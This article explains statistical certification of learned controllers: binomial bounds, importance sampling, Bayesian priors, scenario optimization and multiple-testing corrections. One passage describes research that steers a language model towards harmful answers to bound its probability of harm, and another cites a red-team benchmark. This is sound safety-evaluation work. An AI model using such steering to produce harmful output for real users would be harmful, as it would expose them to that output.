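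Dietrich and colleagues tested their weighted bound on a car that must brake behind another car. They computed which starting positions would be safe under hard braking, then simulated gentler braking, which caused a collision in 0.845% of cases. For every tenfold increase in runs, the gap between their bound and the true value shrank about tenfold, while the gap for the exact bound shrank only about threefold. That advantage cannot last, because the variance of the weighted outcomes never reaches zero in a mixture, so the square-root term eventually dominates. They also simulated a small quadrotor drone that had to stay within a band of heights. With a million runs for each method and δ at one in a million, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the exact bound 1.43%, compared with a true value of about 1.37%.

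Failures are not especially rare in either system. The method would be hard to use if they were, because the formula's last term remains even when every run is safe. With α = 50% and δ = 5%, the utility would need 1,723 safe runs to get the bound below 1%, compared with 299 in an ordinary test. The minimum number of runs still grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a one-in-a-billion tolerance would need billions of runs.

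A better formula could lower that number, but not below 299 unless the tester assumes something about which scenarios cause failures. If the scenarios are divided into 100 groups, each with probability 1% under the stated distribution, at least one group has at most a 1% chance of being drawn on each run. This holds for any fixed sampling distribution, because sampling some groups more often means sampling others less often. A controller that fails on exactly that group has p = 1%, but its probability of passing 298 runs is at least 0.99²⁹⁸, which is just over 5%.

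Importance sampling is more useful when a controller is close to the limit. Suppose p is 0.9% and the search has found the failure region perfectly. With α = 50%, the weighted test needs about 23,000 runs for a 90% chance of getting the bound below 1%, whereas the ordinary test needs about 82,000. If p is 0.5%, the weighted test needs about 3,700 runs and the ordinary test needs 2,546. Neither weighted figure includes the runs used in the search.

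### Estimates for rarer events

Much of the recent work on rare failures tries to estimate p, which takes more runs than showing that p is below a limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that plain sampling needs about 100/p runs to estimate p to within 10%. If p is one in 100,000, that is 10 million runs. Showing that p is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs, provided none of them fails.

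*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a method intended to reduce the number of runs needed with computationally demanding simulators. Dietrich and colleagues also cite a 2025 method by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer that makes importance sampling more practical for large systems and long episodes. Dietrich and colleagues add that confidence in an ordinary importance sampling estimate is hard to quantify when simulations are limited. An accurate estimate may therefore still be unsuitable for a certificate, because the tester cannot say how often the method would be wrong.

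Subset simulation avoids needing a number of runs proportional to 1/ε, but it requires a score that rises as a scenario approaches failure, such as the heaviest load on any line during the day. If one day in ten exceeds a first threshold, one in ten of those exceeds a second, and so on, then six stages reach a probability of one in a million with perhaps a thousand runs each. The runs within a stage are usually small modifications of one another, so they are not independent and the binomial formula does not apply here either.

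*SCARCE* (2026) learns the score from data when no expert could write one down, and it lets the tester stop at an intermediate stage and still report a valid one-sided bound. Any staged method is weak against failures that give no warning, such as a software crash on an ordinary calm day. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software usually fails because of specific, unobvious combinations of events, not because an identifiable stress becomes too great. Neural networks may well fail the same way.

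### What a failure search can prove

A pure failure search chooses each scenario based on earlier results, solely to find failures. Its runs are neither independent nor drawn from the stated distribution, so 40 failures in 100 runs cannot be used to estimate p as 40%, and finding no failures does not give an upper bound on p.

Such a search can support a lower bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, steer a language model towards harmful answers to a fixed prompt and add up the model's own probabilities for the harmful answers they find. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however biased the search was, so the bound holds with certainty instead of with 95% confidence. They contrast this with the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose lower limit stays at zero until plain sampling finds a harmful answer.

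The same reasoning works for a controller if the tester can calculate the probability of the failure scenarios. If a search found unsafe scenarios with a combined probability of 1.2% under the stated distribution, the utility could reject the controller without running the full test. If their combined probability was below 1%, the utility would still have to draw fresh scenarios and run the exact test.

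## How likely a certified controller is to be unsafe

The accept or reject rule limits the chance that an unsafe controller passes the test to δ. But someone holding a certificate usually wants to know how likely the certified controller is to be unsafe. The rule does not limit that probability, which can be anything from 0 to 100% depending on which controllers vendors submit.

### A hundred candidates

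Suppose vendors submit 100 controllers to the utility. Ninety have a p just above the 1% limit and ten have a p of 0.5%. The utility runs each one on 1,000 fresh days and accepts those with at most 4 unsafe days.

| Candidates | Number | Chance of passing | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (p just above 1%) | 90 | 2.9% | 2.6 |
| Safe (p = 0.5%) | 10 | 44% | 4.4 |

On average seven controllers pass, and 2.6 of them, or 37%, are unsafe. The test worked as intended and rejected 97% of the unsafe controllers. But unsafe candidates outnumbered safe ones nine to one, so the few that passed by chance make up a large share of all that passed.

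If 10 of 100 candidate controllers were unsafe, only 0.7% of the certified ones would be unsafe. If all 100 were unsafe, about three would be certified, all wrongly.

In general, let π be the share of candidates that are unsafe, a the chance that an unsafe one passes, and b the chance that a safe one passes. By Bayes' theorem,

P(unsafe | certified) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

The error level δ limits a, but the chance that a certified controller is unsafe also depends on π and b. A longer test raises b, but this helps only so much. Even if every safe controller passed, a 5% pass rate among the unsafe ones would let through 4.5 unsafe controllers for every 10 safe ones, so 31% of certified controllers would be unsafe. Lowering a works better. If the utility allowed only 1 unsafe day in 1,000, about 10% of certified controllers would be unsafe, but only one safe controller in 25 would pass.

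The 37% also depends on the unsafe controllers being only just over the limit. If their p were 1.5%, the share would be 1.6%, and if it were 2%, the share would be 0.03%.

### One name for several risks

Engineers often call δ the consumer's risk, but they also use that name for other probabilities. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) distinguishes the classical consumer's risk from the posterior one. The classical risk is the chance that a product of a given unacceptable reliability passes, and the posterior risk is the chance that a product that passed is unacceptable. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024), which applies an international guide on measurement, adds a "global" risk, the unconditional probability that an item is bad and passes.

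| Probability | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe controller passes | Classical | 2.9% |
| A random candidate is unsafe and passes | Global | 2.6% |
| A certified controller is unsafe | Posterior | 37% |

These probabilities are easy to confuse. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines consumer's risk as the probability that a product passes despite falling short of the criteria, but calculates it as a posterior probability, which is the probability that a product falls short given that it passed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses "false certification" in the classical sense, for the probability that an unsafe model passes. It calculates that a language model with a 0.1% rate of harmful output has a 73.1% chance of a clean record on a benchmark of 313 prompts. This does not mean that 73.1% of models with clean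 records produce harmful output at that rate.

The conformity guide also defines a "specific" risk, which depends on the exact test result. In the example, it varies widely among controllers that pass:

| Unsafe days in 1,000 | Chance that the controller is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 49% |

A certificate that reports only "passed" hides this difference, so it should also state the count.

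### An experiment that measured both rates

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) measured how far the two error rates can diverge. The method starts with a fixed pool of recorded robot episodes, some of which exceeded a budget for safety costs. A learned score ranks the episodes by how safe they look, and the method searches for a top slice of the ranking with at most 25% of episodes over budget. A new controller then learns by imitating that slice. The certificate covers only the share of unsafe episodes in the slice, not the controller.

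The method has three steps.

1. Draw 200 episodes at random from the pool and check whether each went over budget.
2. Take the top 15% of the ranking and count the checked episodes in it that were unsafe. Test, with an error level of 10%, whether the slice could be more than 25% unsafe. The count follows a hypergeometric distribution, the counterpart of the binomial for draws without replacement from a finite pool.
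3. If the slice passes, try a larger one, and continue until one fails. Certify the last slice that passed. If the top 15% fails, refuse to certify anything.

With probability at least 90%, this procedure does not certify a slice that breaks the 25% limit. The limit on error is unconditional, because it counts refusals as correct outcomes. Dividing by the chance of getting a certificate at all gives a limit for someone who already has one:

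P(wrong | certified) = P(wrong and certified) / P(certified) ≤ δ / P(certified).

If the method certifies half the time, at most 20% of its certificates are wrong. If it certifies less than 10% of the time, the formula gives no useful limit.

The benchmark records the cost of every episode, so Haroon and Fleming could check each certificate against the truth. They repeated the draw of labelled episodes 2,000 times for each task, training seed and sample size, across 14 simulated tasks. The unconditional error rate stayed below 10% everywhere and peaked at 7.8%. The conditional rate was a different story. These are some of the results with 200 labels, with the limit from the formula in the last column:

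| Task | Certified | Certified and wrong | Wrong, if certified | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | Nearly 100% | 0.3% | 0% | 10% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% | 15% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% | 42% |
| PointGoal2 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

Haroon and Fleming describe the conditional rate as running from 7% to nearly 100%, though their results round to 0% for two tasks. On PointGoal2 and Ant, even the safest-looking slice is more than 25% unsafe, so the method is right to refuse nearly every time, and any certificate it does issue is wrong. The same is true for a utility whose 100 candidates are all unsafe.

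A user with a single sample of 200 labels does not know how often the method would certify. Haroon and Fleming estimate this rate from the same labels and use a cautiously low value in the formula. They tested the resulting limit on 40 combinations of task and training seed. It held in all 24 combinations where the method certified at least a tenth of the time, but in only one of the other 16, where a warning would be most useful.

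A regulator that tests many controllers has an easier task because it can observe the pass rate. If 60% of controllers pass at δ = 5%, at most 8.3% of certificates are wrong in the long run. In the example of 100 candidates, 7% pass, so the limit is 72%, about twice the true figure of 37%. The limit is crude, but the regulator can calculate it without knowing any controller's p.

Training only on episodes within budget does not guarantee a safe controller either. Such controllers exceeded the average cost budget on 3 of 20 tasks. Haroon and Fleming therefore ran the trained controllers and applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to the number of episodes over budget. Pooled over 15 tasks, the upper bound on the probability that an episode goes over budget was 22.4% for controllers trained on the selected data and 62.7% for those trained on all the data. Because they pooled several training runs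 per task, these figures apply to a controller picked at random from the group, and an individual controller could be much worse.

### A guarantee over a population of controllers

The DEPLOY-RL scheme of Jang and colleagues, which returns "deploy", "no-deploy" or "abstain", treats the controller as a random draw from a population. A neural network uses a controller's stress-test results to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether its failure rate exceeds 5%. The scheme then measures how far such predictions fall short of the labels for 500 other controllers, each already labelled safe (0) or unsafe (1).

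For each of the 500 controllers, the shortfall is the label minus the prediction, or zero if the difference is negative. The scheme takes the 451st smallest shortfall as a safety margin and deploys a new controller only if its prediction plus the margin is at most 5%. If the new controller comes from the same population, its own shortfall exceeds the margin at most 10% of the time. The scheme can deploy an unsafe controller only when that happens, so the probability that a new controller is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%.

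The proof makes four assumptions. The new controller and the 500 must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. The labels must come from scenarios that the stress tests did not use, and the network must have learned from controllers other than these 501. The tolerance must be below 50%, which is no real restriction.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Jang and colleagues produced their 500 controllers from 18 training configurations and 28 random seeds. A vendor that uses a different training method or submits only its best result is outside that population. When the researchers carried the scheme over from one simulated plant to another, the share of deployed controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to between 12% and 15%. The binomial rule does not need this assumption because it treats each controller separately.

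The 4.4% is the share of deployed controllers that were unsafe, whereas the theorem bounds the joint probability that a controller is unsafe and deployed. Dividing that bound by the share of controllers deployed gives the limit on the unsafe share among them. The reported coverage of 88.6% counts "no-deploy" verdicts as well as deployments. If the scheme deployed 20% of controllers and rejected 68.6%, the coverage would be the same and the theorem would allow half of the deployed controllers to be unsafe. Even if all 88.6% were deployments, the theorem would allow 11.3%. The 4.4% is therefore an encouraging experimental result, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

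The labels are a further weakness because they are estimates. Jang and colleagues use the observed-rate rule, labeling a controller unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of a finite set of scenarios. This rule passes many controllers whose true failure rate is just over the limit. With 500 scenarios, a controller with a true failure rate of 6% is labeled safe about one time in five. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to these estimated labels and argue that the error is small with at least 500 scenarios. That is reasonable if few controllers in the population have failure rates near 5%, but a vendor that trains controllers to meet a 5% limit will probably produce many with rates near it.

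The binomial test could fix this. If a controller were labeled "safe" only when it failed in at most 16 of 500 scenarios, the critical count for a 5% limit at δ = 5%, a truly unsafe controller would be mislabeled at most 5% of the time. Added to the 10%, this gives an upper bound of 15% on the probability of deploying a truly unsafe controller.

### Starting from a prior

The Bayesian approach calculates the probability that a certified controller is unsafe directly. It needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the utility believes about p before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

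pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

The probability of a particular record with k unsafe runs out of n is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the prior density gives the same form as the prior with new exponents, so the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior therefore has the same effect as adding test runs to the record.

A common prior is Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, under which all values of p are equally plausible. After 3 unsafe days in 1,000, the posterior is Beta(4, 998), and the probability that p exceeds 1% is 1.0%.

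The exact upper bound is also the 1 − δ quantile of a Bayesian posterior, Beta(k + 1, n − k), which comes from a Beta(1, 0) prior. The prior's density is proportional to 1/(1 − p), so it puts the most weight on values of p near 1, where the controller almost always fails. The prior is improper, meaning the total area under its density is infinite, but the posterior is proper once there is at least one safe run.

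Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found a sign of this connection when they compared methods for self-driving cars. With no failures, the classical calculation always needed one more trial than the Bayesian one with a uniform prior. The extra trial follows from the formulas, because Beta(1, 1) is Beta(1, 0) plus one imaginary safe run. For the utility, the classical calculation needs 299 trials and the Bayesian one needs 298.

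This does not turn "95% confidence" into "95% probability", except for someone who really holds the Beta(1, 0) prior.

In the example of 100 candidates, a controller with 3 unsafe days has a 32% chance of being unsafe, while the uniform prior gives 1.0% for the same record. The uniform prior assumes that fewer controllers meet the limit, 1% compared with 10% in the example. But it spreads the rest evenly up to p = 100%, so nearly all of its unsafe controllers are unsafe often enough to fail the test. In the example, every unsafe controller is just over the limit, where the test is most likely to pass it by mistake.

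### A Bayesian test of landing controllers

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, put a uniform prior on the probability that a controller safely lands a simulated aircraft-like vehicle. A landing is safe only if position, speed and pitch are all within tolerance and both landing legs touch down. They require a safe landing at least 95% of the time, and after each simulated landing they update the posterior probability that the controller meets this requirement. They approve the controller if that probability reaches 95%, reject it if the probability falls to 5%, and otherwise continue testing, running at least 30 landings and at most 100.

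The 12 controllers tested were snapshots from the training of two common reinforcement-learning algorithms. The method rejected nine, approved one and left two undecided. One of the undecided controllers landed safely 95.7% of the time, so it would have passed a rule based on the observed rate, but the posterior probability that it met the requirement was only 57%. The approved controller had a success rate of 99.0% and a 96.5% posterior probability of meeting the requirement.

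The paper reports that this approval came after 74 landings, which does not fit its stated rule. With a uniform prior, approval takes 58 landings if none is unsafe and 92 if one is.

After the full 100 landings, the method approves a controller with at most one unsafe landing, as does the exact binomial rule with ε and δ both at 5%. The uniform prior therefore changes how the result is interpreted more than which controllers are approved. Jiang and Yang call 1 minus the posterior probability the "false-approval risk", but they did not measure how often approved controllers turn out to be unsafe, and leave that to future work. Without such a check, confidence in the 96.5% depends on accepting the assumption that all failure rates were equally likely beforehand.

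### The case for priors, and the danger

The best argument for a prior is that the test record is rarely the only evidence. The utility may know how earlier controllers from the same vendor performed, or that a simple, well-understood safety system can override the controller. The exact bound does not use this evidence. A Bayesian calculation can, and it gives the probability that the controller is unsafe, which is what a buyer wants to know.

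A controller can pass because of the prior alone. With the prior Beta(1, 299), the probability that p exceeds 1% is 4.95% before any testing, so a vendor who held this belief could approve its own controller without testing it on a single day. Subtler priors are harder to spot. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a full distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusions are very sensitive to these assumptions when failures are few or absent, as they are in certification.

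In Haroon and Fleming's experiment, a standard posterior calculation with a convenient prior put the chance that a certified slice broke the 25% limit at 4% on average, but the actual figure was 43%. The prior did not account for how many pools were so contaminated that they could pass only when the sample looked cleaner than the pool.

Wilson and Farrow suggest using the producer's prior to choose the length of the test, since the producer bears the cost of failing it. To judge the result, they recommend instead the consumer's prior or a sceptical one, which might give only a 5% probability that the product meets its target. This is sensible, but as the comparison with the uniform prior showed, a low probability of meeting the target isn't enough to make a prior cautious, because it also matters how far from the limit the prior places the unsafe controllers.

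### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a response to this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor has to supply three things:

- a goal g, a failure probability well below the tolerance ε that the developers aimed for;
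- θ, the probability that they achieved it;
- a floor, the lowest failure probability that is physically possible.

Infinitely many priors fit this description. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst one has only two possible values of p. If the test has no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the tolerance. This makes the good controllers as bad as they can be and the bad ones as hard to detect as possible. After n safe runs,

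P(p ≤ ε) ≥ θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ).

If the utility is 90% sure before testing that its controller's p is at most 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% limit, it needs 76 safe days to be 95% sure that p is below 1%. If it is only 10% sure before testing, it needs 517 safe days. The exact binomial test requires 299 in either case.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the classical analysis. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

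Justifying the 90% then takes most of the effort. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, had no safety faults over long use. This may be possible for a simple emergency-braking system, but it is much harder for a new kind of learned controller, and a utility buying its first one has no such record. A utility that cannot support a value for θ should use the exact bound.

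The method can also be very sensitive to the floor once a failure occurs. For 90% confidence in the 0.01% goal, a single unsafe day raises the number of days the utility needs from 76 to 992 if the floor is one in a million, and to 3,054 if it is 10⁻¹⁵, the value Zhao and colleagues use for deaths per mile. The exact test needs 473 days. The worst prior now puts the good controllers at the floor, where even one failure would be extremely unlikely, so a failure is strong evidence that the controller is not one of them. This probably explains most of the gap between two results in the same paper. After 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim of being slightly safer than human drivers, and the conservative one requires 79 billion.

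Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for the probability of meeting a limit is not the worst case for the average failure rate, so using it to assess that rate gives results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor in a self-driving car that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They found that if the log doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure, even an assessment meant to be conservative can be dangerously optimistic. A utility that plans a Bayesian assessment should therefore record overloads, blackouts and crashes separately, even if its binomial test counts them all as unsafe days.

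## Retraining, choosing among controllers and stopping early

The binomial calculation assumes that nothing about the test depends on its results. The controller must be final before the tester draws the scenarios, the number of runs must be fixed in advance, and each controller gets one attempt. Developers reasonably want to fix failures, compare versions and stop once the answer looks clear. Any of these can raise the chance of false certification far above δ, but each has a remedy.

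### Training or tuning on the test scenarios

Suppose a vendor's controller has 5 unsafe days in 1,000 and fails. The vendor asks for the records of those five days and adds a rule for each one that makes the controller take a prepared series of safe actions when demand and weather match the record exactly. The patched controller has no unsafe days in the same 1,000, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.30%. But a new day will practically never match one of the records, so p is practically unchanged.

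The count is no longer binomial, because the vendor changed the controller after seeing the test days. Retraining a neural network on the five failures is less blatant and may lower p, but the vendor can't use the same test days to measure by how much, because the new count reflects both improvement and memorisation. The same problem arises if the vendor uses the test count to choose a training setting or decide when to stop training.

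The remedy is to draw new days after every change. This is easy in a simulator, but recorded data from a real system may be scarce. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) explains that keeping more records for testing tightens the bound but makes the design worse, because fewer records are left for training.

### Designing and certifying on the same scenarios

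For some simple controllers, the scenario approach lets the engineer use the same scenarios to design the controller and to certify it. The engineer draws n scenarios and finds the design that minimizes an objective while remaining safe in all of them. The problem must be convex, which means roughly that if two designs are safe in a scenario, any blend of them is too, and that every local minimum of the objective is also a global minimum. The best design must also be unique.

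Suppose the utility has a control rule with five adjustable numbers, such as reserve levels for five batteries, and picks the cheapest values that keep all n days safe. The design has no unsafe days by construction. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) states the guarantee for such a design with d parameters. Its p exceeds ε with probability at most δ if

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

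This is the formula for a held-out test that allows d − 1 unsafe runs. With d = 5, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the utility needs 913 days, not 299. With only 299 days, the chance that p exceeds 1% could be as high as 82%.

The formula follows from the geometry of convex problems. With d parameters, at most d scenarios determine the best design, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. In the worst case, exactly d scenarios determine the design.

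1. Pick any d of the n scenarios and find the best design for those alone. Let p be its failure probability, which is random because it depends on the scenarios picked.
2. This is also the best design for all n scenarios if it is safe in the other n − d. Given p, the probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.
3. There are C(n, d) ways to pick d scenarios, and exactly one of them gives the final design. So C(n, d) times the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ must equal 1, for every n from d upwards. Only one distribution of p satisfies this, the one with P(p ≤ v) = vᵈ.
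4. The probability that the final design has a p above ε is therefore C(n, d) ∫ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵈ d vᵈ⁻¹ dv, integrated from ε to 1 (the d before vᵈ⁻¹ is the number of parameters). Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum above.

With one parameter, the requirement is 299 days, the same as for a held-out test with no failures. A utility that sets a single battery reserve to the largest shortfall in 299 simulated days can therefore certify that reserve without simulating more days.

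*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) attributes to Campi and Garatti (2008) the assumption that each sampled problem has a proper, unique solution. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) applies the same exact bound to power systems. Engineers often use a simpler formula, n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), as in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026). This formula is valid but wasteful, requiring 1,600 days in the five-parameter example.

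The scenario approach does not cover a typical neural network, because training one is not a convex problem. Even if it were, a small network with 5,000 parameters would need more than 500,000 days. Paccagnan and colleagues get around both obstacles with a procedure that wraps any training method in a loop:

1. Train a controller on a small part of the data.
2. Run it on all the remaining scenarios and find the one with the worst violation.
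3. Add that scenario to the training data and retrain. Stop when every remaining scenario is safe.
4. Compute an upper bound on p from the total number of scenarios and the number used in training.

The bound is low if the controller learned to handle the whole dataset from a small part of it. The number of parameters does not enter the calculation. Paccagnan and colleagues contrast this bound with older ones, which depend on the complexity of the whole class of possible controllers and are often too loose to be informative.

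The procedure suits a developer with scarce data better than a certifier, who receives a sealed controller and can't check which scenarios were used to build it. When a simulator can easily produce new scenarios, a separate test on them is simpler and requires less trust in the developer.

### Twenty attempts at one certificate

Testing more controllers raises the chance of certifying an unsafe one, even when each is tested on fresh scenarios. Suppose a vendor trains 20 controllers, all with p just above the limit, and gives each an independent test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ for m tests with error δ. With the utility's 1,000-day test, whose worst-case error is 2.9%, the chance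 for 20 controllers is 44%.

The test's guarantee still holds for each controller individually, since each has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the vendor will offer the utility whichever controller passed, and in this example that controller is certain to be unsafe.

A regulator can use the same test for every unrelated company that applies, as long as it promises only that each unsafe controller is unlikely to pass. The correction matters when someone searches through many attempts for a pass. The simplest way for the vendor to avoid it is to compare its 20 controllers on one set of days, pick a favourite, and submit only that one to a test on new days. Because this is the only test, it can use the full 5%.

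### Dividing the error level

If several controllers must go through the final test, the utility can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of controllers. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so with 20 controllers at 0.25% each, the chance of at least one error is at most 5%. This holds even if all 20 run on the same days and their results are strongly related.

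Testing more controllers lengthens each test only modestly, because the number of runs required depends on the logarithm of δ. With twenty controllers, a clean record must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, which takes 597 runs per controller instead of the 299 needed for a single controller. With a thousand controllers, each test would need 986 clean runs.

But the utility has to lengthen the test. If it kept to 1,000 days, a controller could have at most 1 unsafe day and still pass, down from 4, and a good controller with p = 0.3% would pass 20% of the time instead of 82%. To give that controller a 90% chance of passing, the utility needs about 2,250 days, compared with 1,049 for a single controller.

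Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use this kind of correction to choose settings for trained models. If the total error probability is at most δ = 0.05, we can be at least 95% confident that every candidate that passes is safe enough. The user may then pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data.

### A verdict that depended on the correction

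*CORE-RL* shows what the correction does in practice. It tests four controllers in each of three simulated environments: a four-legged robot with a speed limit, and a car and a simple point robot that must each reach a goal. Two of the controllers come from the standard training algorithms PPO and TRPO, and two from versions of these that penalise safety costs during training. GS and colleagues trained each controller once, froze it, and ran 10,000 episodes in each test condition.

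A controller again fails a scenario if it does not complete the task or if it exceeds the safety budget, which is 100 here. The table gives the failure rates observed without added noise, and the upper bounds for the controllers near or under the 5% limit.

| Training method | Four-legged robot | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| PPO with safety penalty | 80.9% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
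| TRPO | 99.9% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% (bound 1.0%) | 4.6% (bound 5.1%) | 2.9% (bound 3.3%) |

Only two of the twelve pass. The car trained by TRPO with a penalty is the closest failure. It missed its task in 1.64% of episodes (a bound of 2.0%) and broke its safety budget in 3.00% (a bound of 3.4%). Either rate alone would have passed, but the combined rate of 4.60% has a bound of 5.10%, which is too high to pass.

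GS and colleagues divided their 10% error level among nine noise settings, which is a Bonferroni correction. Without it, this car's bound would have been 4.9%. The correction lowers the number of episodes a controller can fail and still pass from 471 to 450 out of 10,000. The car failed in 460, so it would have passed without the correction.

Whether the correction was right depends on what the buyer wants to know. GS and colleagues needed it because they wanted a map of the noise levels at which each controller is safe, and anyone reading such a map looks for passes among nine results. A buyer who cared only about the noise-free condition, and had said so in advance, could have used the full 10% and accepted the car.

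On this car's map, the controller fails without noise but passes when moderate Gaussian noise disturbs its actions, with 444 failures in 10,000 episodes at one noise level and 435 at a higher one. The noise probably does not help it drive. The controller is very close to the limit, and the count varies by about 21 from one set of 10,000 episodes to the next, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Gaussian noise in its observations, however, raises the failure rate to 74% even at the lower level.

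The correction also keeps the chance of any false pass below 10% only within each combination of controller, environment and type of noise. There are at least 36 combinations, with nine results each. To keep that chance below 10% across all 324 results, the limit would have to fall to about 426 failures. The two controllers that passed without noise had 81 and 287 failures, so they would still pass.

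### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-order testing uses the full δ for each test instead of dividing it among the candidates. The tester lists the candidates before seeing any test results, tests them in that order, and stops at the first one that fails. Every candidate before that one is certified.

The chance of certifying any unsafe candidate is at most δ, however long the list is. Testing stops at the first failure, so if the list contains unsafe candidates, the procedure can certify one only if the first of them passes. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ.

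The order is hard to choose. A poor candidate at the front blocks all those behind it, so the tester wants to start with the one most likely to be safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the test data must not influence the order. The tester can use earlier experiments on separate data to choose it, and often there is a natural order, such as from the most cautious setting to the least cautious. The tester can also start from several points in the list if each start gets its own share of δ.

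### Tuning a safety filter by exact tests

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses fixed-order testing to tune a safety filter. The filter predicts the effect of each action a learned controller chooses before the machine takes it. If the action would bring the machine too close to a limit, the filter changes it as little as possible. The predictions come from a Koopman model, which describes complicated motion with nearly linear equations in a larger set of variables. Because the model is imperfect, the filter adds a safety margin.

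The margin is usually chosen to cover 95% of the model's errors on recorded data. Kushwaha and Biron found that this could fail badly once training had changed the controller. For one controller flying a simulated quadrotor, the margin covered only 3% of the errors. The recordings came from a controller that visited different states and took different actions, so this is another case of calibrating on one system and applying the result to another.

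They therefore test the complete system of controller, filter and margin. They set both ε and δ to 5% and try margins of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the calibrated value, in that order. They test each margin on 300 new episodes, and it passes if at most 8 are unsafe. The procedure returns the last margin that passed. By the argument above, the chance that it returns a margin whose true risk exceeds 5% is at most 5%. Their theorem holds regardless of the model's accuracy, and even if a larger margin is not always safer.

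The experiments applied the test to 120 controllers trained by three standard methods on balancing, flying and running tasks. Of these, 78 passed a single test without a filter, and 114 were certified with the filter added after training. The longer list of margins did not give the filtered controllers extra chances, because a controller that fails with the first margin gets no certificate. In 200 further episodes per controller, no certified filtered controller was unsafe more than 3.5% of the time.

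The certificates count only violations of constraints that the filter protects, and on some tasks the filter leaves other constraints unprotected. In a related experiment, a quadrotor trained with the filter never violated its protected constraints, but it violated some other constraint in 12.6% of time steps. Controllers can also lose most of their performance when they are made safe. Ten running robots trained without any safety penalty all gained certificates, but their average score fell from 7,267 to 543, largely because the filter made them move slowly.

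On a task in which a cart balances a pole, every controller failed at the largest margin, which was tested first, because it made the filter's constraints impossible to satisfy together. The procedure therefore never reached the smaller margins. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second order, starting from the calibrated margin, and ran it on new episodes. All 20 controllers they had trained with the filter on this task passed. Because they chose the second order in response to the first failure, they put the total error for the two stages at up to 2δ, or 10%.

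The study revises a first version that Kushwaha and Biron posted in May 2026. They audited that version, repeated every experiment and withdrew several claims, including a 96.8% reduction in violations on one task. The benchmark software had silently replaced their starting conditions with ones that were often outside the safe limits, and the path the quadrotor had to follow required it to exceed its speed limit 41% of the time.

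### Stopping when the bound looks good

A tester who watches the results arrive may want to stop as soon as the upper bound falls below ε. If the utility recomputes the exact bound after each day, it can pass a controller after 299 days with no unsafe outcome, 473 with one, 628 with two, and so on. Each of these tests is valid if the utility plans it in advance, but together they give an unsafe controller several chances to pass.

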